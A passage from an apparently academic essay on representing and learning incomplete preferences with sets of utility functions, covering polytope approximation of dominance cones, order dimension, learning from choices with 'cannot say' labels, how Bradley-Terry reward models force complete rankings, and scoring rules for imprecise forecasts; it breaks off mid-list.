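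With four outcomes, no finite subset may be exact. A fourth patient has lost her sight, hearing and smell, and each treatment restores at most one of them. Each of her utility functions assigns 0 to failure and the following values to the three senses, for some angle θ:

- sight: 1 + cos θ
- hearing: 1 + cos(θ + 120°)
- smell: 1 + cos(θ + 240°)

Her utility set contains one such function for every angle. The three values always add up to 3, so the functions differ only in how they divide a fixed total among the senses. If x, y and z are the changes in the chances of restoring sight, hearing and smell, then no function counts the change as a loss exactly when

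x + y + z ≥ 0 and xy + yz + zx ≥ 0.

These two conditions describe a round cone. Under them, raising the chances for sight and hearing by 0.10 each makes up for a drop of at most 0.05 in the chance for smell. The functions correspond to the points of a circle. No point of a circle is an average of other points on it, so none of the functions is redundant, unlike the average of the sight and hearing utilities.

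Suppose the designer keeps only the six functions at 0°, 60°, 120° and so on. These functions assign the senses the values 2, 0.5 and 0.5, or 1.5, 1.5 and 0, in every possible order. A slice through the true cone at a fixed total gain x + y + z is a disc. Each function contributes a straight line that touches the disc, and the six lines form a regular hexagon around it. The points inside the hexagon but outside the disc are false dominances.

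For example, suppose a second treatment lowers the chance for sight by 0.08 and raises the chances for hearing and smell by 0.24 and 0.09. All six functions give it a higher expected utility than the first. But the function at 30°, which weights sight, hearing and smell at about 1.87, 0.13 and 1, gives it an expected utility about 0.027 lower, so the patient doesn't rank the two treatments. An agent with twelve equally spaced functions, including this one, correctly wouldn't rank them either.

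A designer who prefers the opposite error, false incomparability, can use a polygon inside the disc. The six functions that assign 2, 1 and 0 to the senses in every possible order produce a hexagon whose corners lie on the circle. None of them belongs to the patient's set, and they disagree with one another more often than her functions do, so their only errors are false incomparabilities.

| Number of functions | Surrounding polygon overstates the area by | Inner polygon understates the area by |
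|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.3% | 17.3% |
| 12 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

These percentages are not error rates, because an agent's error rate depends on which comparisons it faces. All the errors lie close to the edge of the disc, so an agent that mostly faces lopsided or clear-cut choices would make few errors.

The agent can also use both polygons. It treats a change as an improvement if it lies in the inner polygon and as no improvement if it lies outside the outer one. If the change lies between them, the agent asks for help. In *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences*, Rudloff and Ulus (2020) use inner and outer approximations in a similar way to compute the prices at which an investor with several utility functions would buy or sell an asset.

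### How the number grows with the number of outcomes

Doubling the number of functions in the table cuts the error to about a quarter. Hoehner (2025), in *From Circles to Convex Bodies*, gives the general rule. In d dimensions, the best approximation of a smooth, curved convex body by a polytope with N flat faces has an error proportional to

N^(−2/(d − 1)).

The gap between a curved surface and a flat face touching it is proportional to the square of the face's width. The surface has d − 1 dimensions, so N faces covering it each have a width of about N^(−1/(d − 1)). Squaring that width gives the exponent in the rule, −2/(d − 1).

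With n outcomes, the differences between lotteries span n − 1 dimensions, so a cross-section of the cone has n − 2. Putting d = n − 2 into the formula gives an error of N^(−2/(n − 3)), so quartering the error requires 2^(n − 3) times as many functions.

| Outcomes | Error is proportional to | Increase in functions that quarters the error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | N^(−2) | 2 times |
| 5 | N^(−1) | 4 times |
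| 6 | N^(−2/3) | 8 times |
| 10 | N^(−2/7) | 128 times |
| 20 | N^(−2/17) | 131,072 times |

In the 1970s, Dudley, and independently Bronshtein and Ivanov, proved that every convex body, smooth or not, can be approximated at least this well by some polytope, with error measured as the largest distance between the two surfaces. *Optimal non-adaptive approximation of convex bodies by polytopes* (2018) adds that the rate cannot be improved for bodies with smooth boundaries. *Optimal Bound on the Combinatorial Complexity of Approximating Polytopes* (Arya and Arya, 2019) notes that Dudley's construction limits the number of faces, while Bronshtein and Ivanov's limits the number of corners. Dudley's is the relevant one for the dominance cone, because the cone's faces correspond to utilities.

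A designer can improve on evenly spaced functions, but only by a constant factor. According to Hoehner, the best polytopes have more faces where the surface is more curved, which here means where the acceptable rates of exchange change fastest. Polytopes that cut into the body in some places and stick out in others also do better than those that surround it. They reduce the total error by about a quarter in the plane, and by a factor that grows with the dimension in high dimensions. However, they produce both false dominance and false incomparability, which is a disadvantage if one is much worse than the other.

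Choosing the functions haphazardly need not make the approximation much worse. If points are drawn at random from the boundary of a smooth body, with a density suited to its curvature, the expected volume error of the polytope they span shrinks at the optimal rate as the number of points grows. This applies directly to the utility set, with utility functions as the points. So a training process that found many correct but arbitrary members of the set would not be at a serious disadvantage.

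The rate in the table depends on how many independent considerations the utilities weigh, so the table isn't necessarily discouraging for a language model, which faces an enormous number of possible outcomes. If every function in the set is a weighted sum of the same three features, such as speed, cost and privacy, the geometry is the same as with four outcomes, however many outcomes there actually are. A small network can therefore represent the preferences of agents whose utilities weigh a few considerations, but not curved cones over many considerations.

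### The dimension of a partial order

The problem changes if the designer cares only about the order among a fixed list of options, not about lotteries. In 1941, Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller defined the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of complete rankings that reproduce it, where one option is above another in the partial order exactly when it is higher in every ranking. The order on the first patient's four treatments has dimension two.

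Drago and colleagues apply this idea to trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's states and actions. They assume finitely many trajectories and a fully known preorder over them. A utility assigns m numbers to each trajectory, and it is compatible with the preorder if one trajectory is at least as good as another exactly when none of its m numbers is lower. They prove that the smallest possible m is the dimension of the preorder, and that constructing a utility with this m is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Under a similar assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of |T|^(1 − ε) of the smallest m, where |T| is the number of trajectories and ε is any positive number.

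They also give a fast method that may use more utilities than necessary. It uses one utility for each option in the largest group in which no two options are ranked against each other. For the first patient's treatments, that group is A+, B and C, so the method would use three utilities where two suffice. A designer can usually accept a few extra outputs, so the difficulty of finding the exact minimum is less of an obstacle than the possibility that the minimum is large.

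It can be as large as half the number of options. Suppose there are n good options and n bad ones, and each good option beats every bad one except its own counterpart, with which it is incomparable. For each pair of counterparts, some utility must place the bad option above the good one. No utility can do this for two pairs. If it placed b₁ above g₁ and b₂ above g₂, then, because g₁ beats b₂ and g₂ beats b₁, it would have to satisfy

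u(b₁) > u(g₁) ≥ u(b₂) > u(g₂) ≥ u(b₁),

which is impossible. So the agent needs at least n utilities. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, works through the case of three pairs, and shows that with a countable infinity of pairs no finite number is enough. He also proves that a partial order on a countable set has a finite representation exactly when its dimension is finite. On uncountable sets this can fail. The third patient's ranking, which gives sight absolute priority, is complete and so has dimension one, but no utility represents it.

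The argument about counterparts applies to lotteries too, so the dimension of the order on any list of lotteries is a lower bound on the number of expected-utility functions. This bound can be far below the number needed. In an example from Drago and colleagues, an agent ranks four trajectories completely, so the dimension is one. One policy yields them, from best to worst, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The first is more likely to yield one of the two best trajectories, but the second is more likely to avoid the worst. The ranking doesn't determine which policy is better, and representing the preferences over lotteries takes three functions.

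The minimum number of utility functions for lotteries is easier to find if the designer already has a finite set of them. A linear program can check whether each function is redundant, meaning that it is a non-negative combination of the others plus a constant. If the cone has an interior, removing redundant functions one at a time leaves the fewest possible.

In *Beyond Scalars*, an unfinished draft, Moosavi Ramezanzadeh and Beresteanu (2025) give each option an interval instead of a number on each criterion. One option ranks above another on a criterion only if their intervals do not overlap, except perhaps at an endpoint. This can reduce the number of criteria needed. The approach is less attractive for lotteries, because such preferences can violate independence, as in Manzini and Mariotti's theory.

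### Describing a utility set without listing it

A utility set can also be described finitely by constraints instead of a list of functions. Two inequalities are enough to compute the fourth patient's preferences exactly, although no finite list of functions is. A designer can specify the constraints and have a program search the functions that satisfy them for the one least favourable to p in a comparison with q. If even that function does not rank q above p, then p is at least as good as q.

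Drago and colleagues define one policy as dominating another if it does at least as well under every utility function consistent with a partial order over trajectories. Their test for dominance checks every complete ranking that extends the order, of which there can be as many as |T|!, where |T| is the number of trajectories. They conjecture that the problem is computationally hard. But a linear program with one variable per trajectory and one constraint per ranked pair can search all the consistent utility functions at once, so the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the number of trajectories. The number of trajectories can, however, grow exponentially with their length.

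Researchers in preference-robust optimisation, a branch of operations research, use the same approach when outcomes vary continuously. In *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider a decision-maker whose utility depends on two attributes and is only partly known. They turn her answers to questions about pairs of lotteries into linear constraints, then choose the option whose lowest expected utility, across all the functions that satisfy the constraints, is highest. Because there are infinitely many such functions, each with infinitely many values, they divide the range of the attributes into triangles and consider only functions that are linear on each triangle. They can then find the worst function for an option by solving a linear program over the function's values at the corners. They also bound how much this approximation changes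 the set of functions, the value of the best option and the choice itself.

To see where such errors come from, suppose the only attribute is survival time, and utility rises from 0 to 1 between 0 and 100 years, by at most 0.02 per year. If the program stores the utility every five years and draws straight lines in between, it needs 21 numbers. The error is largest when the true function rises at the full rate for half of a five-year interval and stays flat for the other half. The function then gains 0.05 over the interval, and the line is off by 0.025 in the middle. The expected utility of any lottery is therefore off by at most 0.025, and so is its worst case. There may be no error if the stored points include every outcome that can occur. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) proves a result of this kind for concave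 utilities.

Such bounds limit how much the decision-maker can lose by relying on the approximation, but they do not guarantee that it preserves her incomparabilities. In the survival example, the errors for two lotteries can have opposite signs, so the estimated difference between the lotteries can be off by up to 0.05, and the program may get comparisons with a smaller margin wrong. A finite subset of a utility set can produce only false dominance, but straight-line versions of the functions can also produce false incomparability because they may not belong to the set.

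## Learning a set of utilities from observed choices

In the examples so far, we knew the patients' utilities, or at least their preferences. A developer usually has only a record of someone's choices and must find utilities that fit it. Whether the developer can detect incomparability from that record depends on which answers the person could give.

### What the data must record

The first patient prefers A+ to A but doesn't rank A+ against B. Four kinds of question would record these two facts differently.

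| Form of answer | A+ or A | A+ or B |
|---|---|---|
| One forced choice | A+ | A+ or B, perhaps varying |
| First, second or "cannot say" | First | Cannot say |
| Every option she would keep | A+ | A+ and B |
| Separate answers for sight and hearing | A+ and A+ | A+ and B |

A single forced choice between A+ and B looks the same whether or not the agent prefers the option it picks, and much existing data has this form. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives the example of an online shop that may record only which of several items a customer clicks.

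Separate answers for each criterion are the most informative, but the developer must know in advance which criteria matter to the person. A "cannot say" button does not require this knowledge, but it is ambiguous. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) separates incomparability caused by a conflict between objectives from incomparability caused by missing information, an unclear question or an inconsistent person, and models only the first. It also offers a fourth label for indifference. Without that label, someone who finds two options equally good would also have to answer "cannot say", and the developer would need the small-improvement test to tell indifference from incomparability.

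According to Drago and colleagues, developers commonly discard the pairs that a person could not rank. This removes all the evidence of a second utility, because the patient's utilities agree on every pair that remains. The sight utility alone would fit the remaining data perfectly, as would the hearing utility or any average of the two. An experiment in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) used artificial data with two objectives, for which the best possible trade-offs were known. Policies missed large parts of the range of trade-offs when they were trained only on pairs where the objectives agreed, on one objective alone, or on labels that reflected a single weighting of the two.

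Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, try to learn several utilities from two-way labels, which record a person's choice between two options. They assume that the person gives her utilities hidden weights and is more likely to choose an option the higher its weighted sum of utilities. The choice probabilities depend only on this sum, so if the weights never change, a single utility function equal to the sum explains the choices equally well. Two-way labels can therefore reveal several utilities only if the weights vary.

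### Why forced choices make a person look inconsistent

Benavoli and colleagues analyse a person whose weights do vary. She has two utilities and is fully rational, but someone forces her to choose between options that are incomparable to her. She draws a weight w at random and picks the option with the higher value of w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂. The weights have mean t, and a number s controls how tightly they cluster around it. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the advantages of x over y on the two utilities, and s is large, she picks x with a probability of about

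Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the first patient behaves like this, with t = 0.5 and s = 25, so τ = 0.1. The advantages of A+ over B are 0.35 and −0.25, so she picks A+ about 80 percent of the time. The advantages of A+ over A are both 0.05, so the weight makes no difference and she always picks A+. An observer who assumes she has a single utility function would wrongly conclude that she makes a mistake in about one in five choices between A+ and B.

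This matters for an assistant that has to decide when to defer. Benavoli and colleagues model a robot that can carry out its own proposal, leave things as they are, or let a person decide. If the robot is certain of the person's utilities but thinks she makes errors when choosing, deferring is never its best option, because she might pick the worse option by mistake. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot that used only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. The simulated people each had one utility and really made errors, so the simulations test the effect of apparent mistakes, not of forced choice itself. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people report that two options are incomparable. They prove that if the person is rational and can do this, neither of the robot's other options dominates deferring.

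Forced choices can still give some evidence of the second utility. On the average of the patient's two utilities, A+ scores 0.05 higher than both A and B. If she had only that average and made errors of a constant size, she would pick A+ equally often in both comparisons. Picking it 80 percent of the time in one and 100 percent in the other is therefore evidence of a second utility. To find that utility, however, a developer would have to repeat the same questions many times and know something about how she resolves conflicts.

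Benavoli and colleagues' conclusion also depends on some randomness in how people settle such conflicts. They cite research on two-stage choice, in which people first narrow a menu to its undominated options and then apply a secondary criterion, which often involves chance. But if the patient always settled these conflicts in favor of sight, her forced choices would be consistent, and the developer could not tell from the data that her preferences were incomplete.

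### A likelihood for chosen subsets

If people can keep several options, a learner can look for utilities that explain which ones they keep. The likelihood of a set of utilities is the probability of the observed choices if those utilities are correct. For choices without errors, Benavoli and colleagues build it from factors that are each 0 or 1, so a single violation rules the utilities out. There are two kinds of factor:

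- For each pair of chosen options, the factor is 0 if one of them scores higher than the other on every utility.
- For each rejected option and each utility, the factor is 0 if the rejected option scores higher on that utility than every chosen option.

Suppose the patient sees treatments A, A+ and B, and keeps A+ and B. Neither A+ nor B scores higher than the other on both of her true utilities, so the first factor is 1. A scores below A+ on both, so the other factors are 1 too.

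The second condition requires only that, on each utility, some chosen option match or beat the rejected one. It can be a different option for each utility. Suppose a candidate hearing utility wrongly gives A 0.40 instead of 0.30, which places it above A+ at 0.35. If the patient sees only A and A+ and keeps A+, the likelihood is 0 and the learner discards the candidate. If B is also on the menu and she keeps both A+ and B, B's hearing score of 0.60 exceeds A's, so the likelihood stays at 1 and the learner does not detect the error.

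With three or more options, the likelihood also does not distinguish between two ways of choosing. From A+, B and C, a patient might keep all three because none dominates another, or only A+ and B because C is not best on either utility. Both choices have likelihood 1 under her true utilities, so the likelihoods are not a probability distribution over subsets. This problem does not arise with pairs, because the two ways of choosing then give the same result.

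To allow for errors, Benavoli and colleagues replace each yes-or-no comparison with a probability that rises smoothly with the difference in utility. If the error size σ is 0.05, the probability that the patient keeps both A+ and B is above 99.9 percent. For A+ and C, which differ by only 0.05 in hearing, it is 76 percent. Pairs with a small margin therefore produce the least reliable labels, even though they are the pairs a learner most needs for locating the edge of the dominance cone.

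Benavoli and Azzimonti ran a simulation with 60 options drawn at random from a line between 1 and 9, and recovered two hidden utilities from 100 choices. The choices they print are between pairs, and 60 options form 1,770 pairs. The Gaussian process favours smooth functions, so data about one option also inform the estimates for neighbouring ones. It also puts a band of uncertainty around each utility. The simulation shows that the method can work, but the test was easy because the choices contained no errors and the learner had the correct number of utilities. They show the result as a graph and don't report accuracy on new choices. They also warn that the computation can grow factorially with the size of the menu.

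### Why choices without risk are not enough

This demonstration recovered the hidden utilities only up to an increasing transformation. Replacing a utility with its cube, for example, would leave its ranking of the options unchanged, so every choice would stay the same. This ambiguity is harmless if the agent will only choose among options of the same kind, but it matters when the agent has to compute expected utilities.

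The same limitation affects a method that needs no training at all. Given a complete and error-free record of which options beat which, the fast method that Drago and colleagues proposed in 2025 first divides the options into chains, within which every pair is ranked. For the patient's treatments, the chains are A and A+, B alone, and C alone. It then builds one ranking for each chain by placing the chain's members above every option with which they are incomparable. One possible result is

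- A+, A, B, C
- B, A+, A, C
- C, A+, A, B

Only the preference for A+ over A appears in all three rankings, as it should. But the resulting utilities are just positions in a ranking, so they don't measure how much better one option is than another.

A ranking of outcomes can leave open which of two lotteries is better, as with the two policies over four trajectories. A learner can get the missing information by asking about lotteries. Suppose a patient can have partial hearing for certain, or a treatment that restores full hearing with probability p and otherwise does nothing. All her utilities assign 0 to no hearing and 1 to full hearing, but one assigns 0.4 to partial hearing and another assigns 0.7. She prefers partial hearing when p is below 0.4 and the risky treatment when p is above 0.7. When p is between 0.4 and 0.7, she cannot say which is better. The ends of this range are the values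 her utilities assign to partial hearing. The learner can find each end to within 0.01 with seven questions, each of which halves the interval where that end must lie.

Someone with a single utility function who can't detect utility differences below a fixed threshold would also answer "cannot say" over a range of choices. The earlier test of mixing both options with a third lottery can distinguish this person from someone with a utility set. When each mixture is half the original option and half the third lottery, the range doubles in width for the person with a single utility function but doesn't change for the person with a utility set.

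Benavoli and colleagues' method would need a different design as well as different data, because it learns a utility for each whole option and so does not guarantee independence.

### Learning as a search for half-spaces

With n fixed outcomes, a utility function rates one lottery at least as high as another when the first minus the second lies in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat surface through the origin. Each utility function in the set has its own half-space, and under the weak unanimity rule the dominance cone is their intersection. So learning a set of K utility functions is the same problem as learning an intersection of K half-spaces from labelled examples, which computer scientists have studied for decades.

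The problem is easy with a single utility function and error-free answers, because each answer gives one linear inequality and a linear program can find utilities that satisfy them all. With several functions, learning that p is at least as good as q still gives a linear inequality for each function. But learning that p is not at least as good as q shows only that at least one function ranks p below q, not which one. With two functions and m such answers, there are 2^m ways to choose one responsible function for each answer.

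The number of examples needed is nevertheless moderate. In 1989 Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved a general result about learners that fit m random examples without error. The probability that the learned rule mislabels more than a fraction ε of new examples is at most

2 · N(2m) · 2^(−εm/2),

where N(2m) is the largest number of ways in which the available rules can label 2m examples. With three outcomes, the differences lie in a plane, and a line through the origin can label 2m points in at most 4m ways. For two utility functions, N(2m) is therefore at most (4m)². About 1,200 random comparisons are then enough to ensure, with 95 percent confidence, that the learned utilities give the wrong answer on at most 5 percent of new comparisons. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number required grows in proportion to K(n − 1)/ε, so doubling the number of outcomes or utilities roughly doubles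 it.

The guarantee assumes that the answers contain no errors and that new comparisons come from the same source as the old ones. A learner trained mostly on clear-cut pairs could satisfy the guarantee and still get most close pairs wrong.

Even with enough data, a computer may not be able to find the utilities quickly. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov showed in 2006 that an algorithm that learns every intersection of n^c half-spaces in n dimensions in polynomial time, for some fixed c above 0, could also solve a lattice problem that researchers believe is hard and that some encryption schemes depend on for their security. The result applies even if the learner may return any efficiently computable rule, such as a neural network, instead of a list of half-spaces. It carries over to utility sets because every direction in the space of differences between lotteries is the direction from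 one lottery to another.

Under the cryptographic assumption, this result rules out a fast method that works for every utility set and every source of comparisons, but a method could still succeed on the utility sets that developers care about. The number of half-spaces in the proof grows with the dimension, whereas an assistant may need only two or three utilities that weigh a few features. With three outcomes and two utilities, a computer can try every way of splitting the examples with two lines, which for 1,200 comparisons means at most about 5.8 million combinations.

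Learning is also easier when the learner can choose its questions. The patient who compared partial hearing with a gamble revealed both her utilities in about 14 answers, far fewer than the 1,200 in the bound for random comparisons. In the 1990s, Stephen Kwek and Leonard Pitt extended this advantage to higher dimensions. Their method learns intersections of half-spaces in polynomial time if it can choose which points to ask about, though its running time also depends on how close the examples lie to the boundary. None of this shows that gradient descent finds the right utilities in practice, which only experiments can settle.

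### Neural networks with several outputs

Machine-learning researchers built networks of the required kind before anyone proposed them for AI safety. In 2015 Ivan Vendrov and colleagues introduced order embeddings, which represent a hierarchy, such as the fact that every dog is an animal, by giving each item a list of numbers. One item is above another if it is at least as high on every number, or at most as high, depending on the convention. Applied to preferences, the method penalises the claim that x is at least as good as y by

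Σ max(0, u(y) − u(x))²,

summed over the utilities. Training reduces this penalty for true claims and raises it to some minimum for false ones. A "cannot say" answer counts as two false claims, one in each direction. With the first patient's true utilities, the claim that A+ is at least as good as B has a penalty of 0.0625, and the reverse claim has a penalty of 0.1225. The false claim that A+ is at least as good as C has a penalty of only 0.0025, so training would push the two treatments further apart on the hearing utility.

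Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, trained a network on chosen subsets instead. Their loss penalizes a chosen option unless, for each other option in the menu, some utility places the chosen one at least 1 higher. It penalizes a rejected option unless some single option in the menu is at least 1 higher on all utilities. The requirement for rejected options is stricter than in the likelihood of Benavoli and colleagues, where different chosen options can beat the rejected one on different utilities. Since the scale of the utilities is free, the network can always stretch them to meet the required gap of 1. Two further terms keep similar options close together and stop the utility values from drifting.

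The method was tested on 14 artificial problems, most of them with 40,960 menus of ten options. The score was the average of the share of chosen options that the network kept and the share of rejected options that it dropped. Random selection scores 50 percent. The network scored higher than this on every problem and averaged over 90 percent on five of them. Performance fell significantly without the term that keeps similar options close together. The network always had two outputs, although one family of problems had five objectives, so some of its errors may come from having too few utilities and not from a failure of training.

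Later work moved from neural networks to Gaussian processes. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) also interprets chosen options as undominated, but replaces the weighted loss, whose weights developers have to tune, with a probability model. Benavoli and colleagues' demonstration uses this approach. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that the same likelihoods can be used with other kinds of model. A neural network trained on them would scale to more data, but would not by itself provide a measure of its uncertainty, which an assistant needs to decide when to defer.

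A developer could also train a network to take two options at once and predict the label directly. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe this as the predominant approach in machine learning, because it turns preference learning into ordinary classification. But the network has to learn transitivity from examples, which takes a lot of data, and its predictions may not match any set of utilities.

### Learning from four labels

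The 2026 model by Drago and colleagues is the closest to a standard method for training on human comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one option depends on the difference in a single utility. They extend it to several utilities and four labels. Let δ₁, …, δ_K be the advantages of the first option over the second on each utility. Each label has a score:

- prefers the first: half the sum of the δ's
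- prefers the second: minus half the sum of the δ's
- indifferent: a constant α
- incomparable: γD + β, where D is the square root of the sum of squared deviations of the δ's from their mean

The probability of each label is proportional to the exponential of its score. D is large when the utilities differ on how much better the first option is, and γ controls how readily the person reports a conflict.

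Suppose we measure the first patient's utilities in percentage points and set α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. A+ is 5 points better than A on both utilities, so D is 0 and she prefers A+ with a probability of about 98 percent. Against B, the advantages are 35 and −25, and she is almost certain to answer "incomparable". Against C, they are 25 and −5, and the probability of "incomparable" is only about 65 percent.

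The difficulty with half-spaces also affects the training of such a model. If a loss is convex, every local minimum is a global one, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a worse one. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more utilities, no reasonable model of the four labels has a convex loss. Suppose one option is far better on the first utility and far worse on the second. "Incomparable" should then be the most likely label, even if we swap the options. A convex loss would force this label to have the same probability everywhere on the line between these two cases, including the midpoint, where the options are equally good on both utilities. But "indifferent" should be the most likely label there, and no assignment of probabilities to the other labels can satisfy all the requirements.

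For utilities that are weighted sums of known features, they bound the gap between the true and the learned label probabilities. The gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If training finds the best possible parameters, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. If training stops at a local minimum, the bound has an extra term that more data does not remove. That term is proportional to how often the person answers "incomparable", so the guarantee is weakest for people whose preferences are most incomplete.

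The paper avoids this problem for two utilities and a fixed number of features by dividing the search into a polynomial number of convex problems and solving each one. It leaves the case of three or more utilities open. It also assumes that the developer knows the number of utilities, since finding the smallest number is NP-hard even when the preferences are fully known. Its experiment only illustrates the method in a simulated grid world and does not test it with human answers.

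Even perfect knowledge of the label probabilities does not determine the utilities. If we multiply the difference between the utilities by some factor, keep their sum the same, and divide γ by that factor, every probability stays the same. This matters if an agent applies the unanimity rule to the learned utilities, because the rule can conflict with the labels. With γ = 0.5, a treatment that is 40 points better for sight and 2 points worse for hearing gets the label "prefers the first" with a probability of about 98 percent, although the unanimity rule would make the pair incomparable. When β is 0, the model makes a preference more likely than incomparability exactly when two blends of the utilities rank the options the same way. One blend gives sight a weight of about 0.85 and hearing about 0.15, the other reverses the weights, and together they form the utility set that matches the labels.

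With two utilities, a developer can correct for this by fixing γ at 1/√2 (about 0.71) during training, which makes the learned utilities coincide with the blends. A higher fixed γ brings the learned utilities closer together than the blends, which leads to false dominance under the unanimity rule.

The problem is more serious with three or more utilities, because the model depends on the δ's only through their sum and through D, and infinitely many rotations of the utilities leave both unchanged. Drago and colleagues prove that the labels cannot be used to distinguish between these rotations, whereas with two utilities the only ambiguity besides the scale is their order. The reason can be seen in the dominance cone. When β is 0, the model's boundary between preference and incomparability for three utilities is a round cone. For γ ≈ 0.61, it is the same cone as that of the fourth patient,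 whose preferences over sight, hearing and smell required infinitely many utility functions. No value of γ produces the flat-faced cone of a person with three utilities.

With four or more utilities, a round cone fails a simpler test. The test requires "incomparable" to be the most likely label in every extreme conflict, and a preference to be more likely than incomparability whenever all the utilities agree. No value of γ guarantees both. A developer who needs more than two utilities would do better to keep the four labels but replace D with a measure that depends on whether the utilities disagree about which option is better, rather than on how much their advantages differ.

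## Whether the training loss rewards incompleteness

Developers who fine-tune a language model on forced choices first train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single number, and then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. The usual loss for the reward model comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts that a person picks x over y with probability

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

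and r is the reward. The loss on each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Benavoli and Azzimonti class this as a random utility model. It assumes that the person has one utility function and that random noise, with what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, disturbs her comparisons.

### How the Bradley-Terry loss completes preferences

Suppose the first patient tosses a coin whenever her sight and hearing utilities rank two treatments differently. When they rank them the same way, she picks the better treatment 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks the worse one by mistake. A developer collects an equal number of choices for each of three comparisons and fits the rewards to them.

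| Comparison | Observed | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
| B over A | 50% | 64% |

The loss is lowest when the model predicts the right total number of wins for each treatment. A+ wins 0.9 of its comparisons with A and 0.5 of those with B, so its two predicted probabilities must add up to 1.4. The data are symmetric between A+ and A, so we can set B's reward to 0, A+'s to x and A's to −x. Solving σ(2x) + σ(x) = 1.4 gives x ≈ 0.58.

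The fitted rewards rank A+ above B and B above A. An agent that maximised them would always take A+ over B, although the patient does not rank the two. More data of the same kind would not change this, because these rewards are the best fit to her true choice frequencies. The predicted probability of A+ over B does depend on the mix of questions. It would approach 75 percent if almost all the comparisons were between A+ and A, and 50 percent if almost none were. But as long as all three pairs appear in the data, B's reward ends up strictly between the other two, because a reward as high as A+'s would predict too many wins for B and one as low as A's would predict too few.

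People's choices may depend on something the developer did not record, such as which criterion they had in mind. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues described how standard preference learning then in effect combines the conflicting rankings by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often voters place them above the others.

The false rankings come from using a single reward, not from the logarithm. With one reward per option, log-odds add up along a chain, so even odds between A+ and B and between B and A imply even odds between A+ and A, but the odds in the data are nine to one. A model with two utilities can instead predict a 90 percent chance of choosing the option both favour, and 50 percent when they conflict. This model matches all three frequencies, and its average loss is 0.570 per comparison, against 0.619 for the best single reward. So the ordinary loss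 can favour incompleteness, provided that the developer includes an incomplete model among the candidates and specifies how conflicts affect choices. This advantage depends on the patient settling conflicts by coin toss, and would disappear if the patient always settled them in favour of sight.

### Scoring a set directly

A more ambitious loss would score the set itself, so that a learner does best by reporting exactly the set it holds. For single probabilities, such losses exist and are called strictly proper scoring rules. One is the Brier score. If a forecaster reports a probability q of rain, her loss is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it does not. If she believes the chance of rain is 60 percent, she expects a loss of (q − 0.6)² + 0.24, which she minimizes only by reporting 0.6. The logarithmic loss is also strictly proper.

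Now suppose a second forecaster can say only that the chance lies between 50 and 70 percent. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no strictly proper scoring rule of the usual kind exists for such reports. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version and spell out its assumptions:

- The loss depends only on the report and on what happens.
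- The loss is a single real number.
- Similar reports receive similar losses.
- If one report is rational, so is any other that does at least as well whatever happens.
- Every forecaster, precise or imprecise, regards only her own belief as a rational report. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler call this strict immodesty.

A short argument shows why these assumptions conflict for a single event. Suppose precise forecasts receive their Brier scores, so a forecast of 60 percent has a loss of 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. Suppose also that the interval from 50 to 70 percent has a loss of 0.16 if it rains. If the interval's loss for dry weather is 0.36 or more, the forecast of 60 percent does at least as well whatever happens, so the imprecise forecaster may report 60 percent instead. If that loss is lower, say 0.30, a forecaster who believes exactly 60 percent expects to lose 0.216 by reporting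 the interval and 0.24 by honestly reporting 60 percent. Changing the interval's loss for rain does not help, because precise forecasts vary continuously and one of them matches any loss within their range. A loss outside that range fails for similar reasons.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, reach a related result through the weak unanimity rule. They call a scoring rule proper only if the honest report has at least as high an expected score as every other report under every probability in the forecaster's set. They prove that such a rule must give all reports the same score. If a forecaster takes every probability of rain from 0 to 1 seriously, her honest report is complete ignorance, and it must score at least as well as any other report whether or not it rains. A forecaster with a precise belief could then report complete ignorance without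 losing anything, and she would gain by it unless the scores were equal.

This definition of honesty is demanding because it requires the honest report to be comparable with every alternative. A developer might require only that no alternative beat the honest report. That is easier to satisfy, but many false reports could then pass too.

### What carries over to utilities

The theorem carries over exactly if we try to elicit a set of utilities by offering treatments as rewards. Suppose a patient gives restored sight a weight w and restored hearing a weight 1 − w. A treatment's expected utility is then w times its chance of restoring sight plus 1 − w times its chance of restoring hearing. This is also the formula for an expected score when the chance of rain is w. For each q between 0 and 1, a developer could offer a treatment with the following chances:

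- sight: 0.5 − 0.5(1 − q)²
- hearing: 0.5 − 0.5q²

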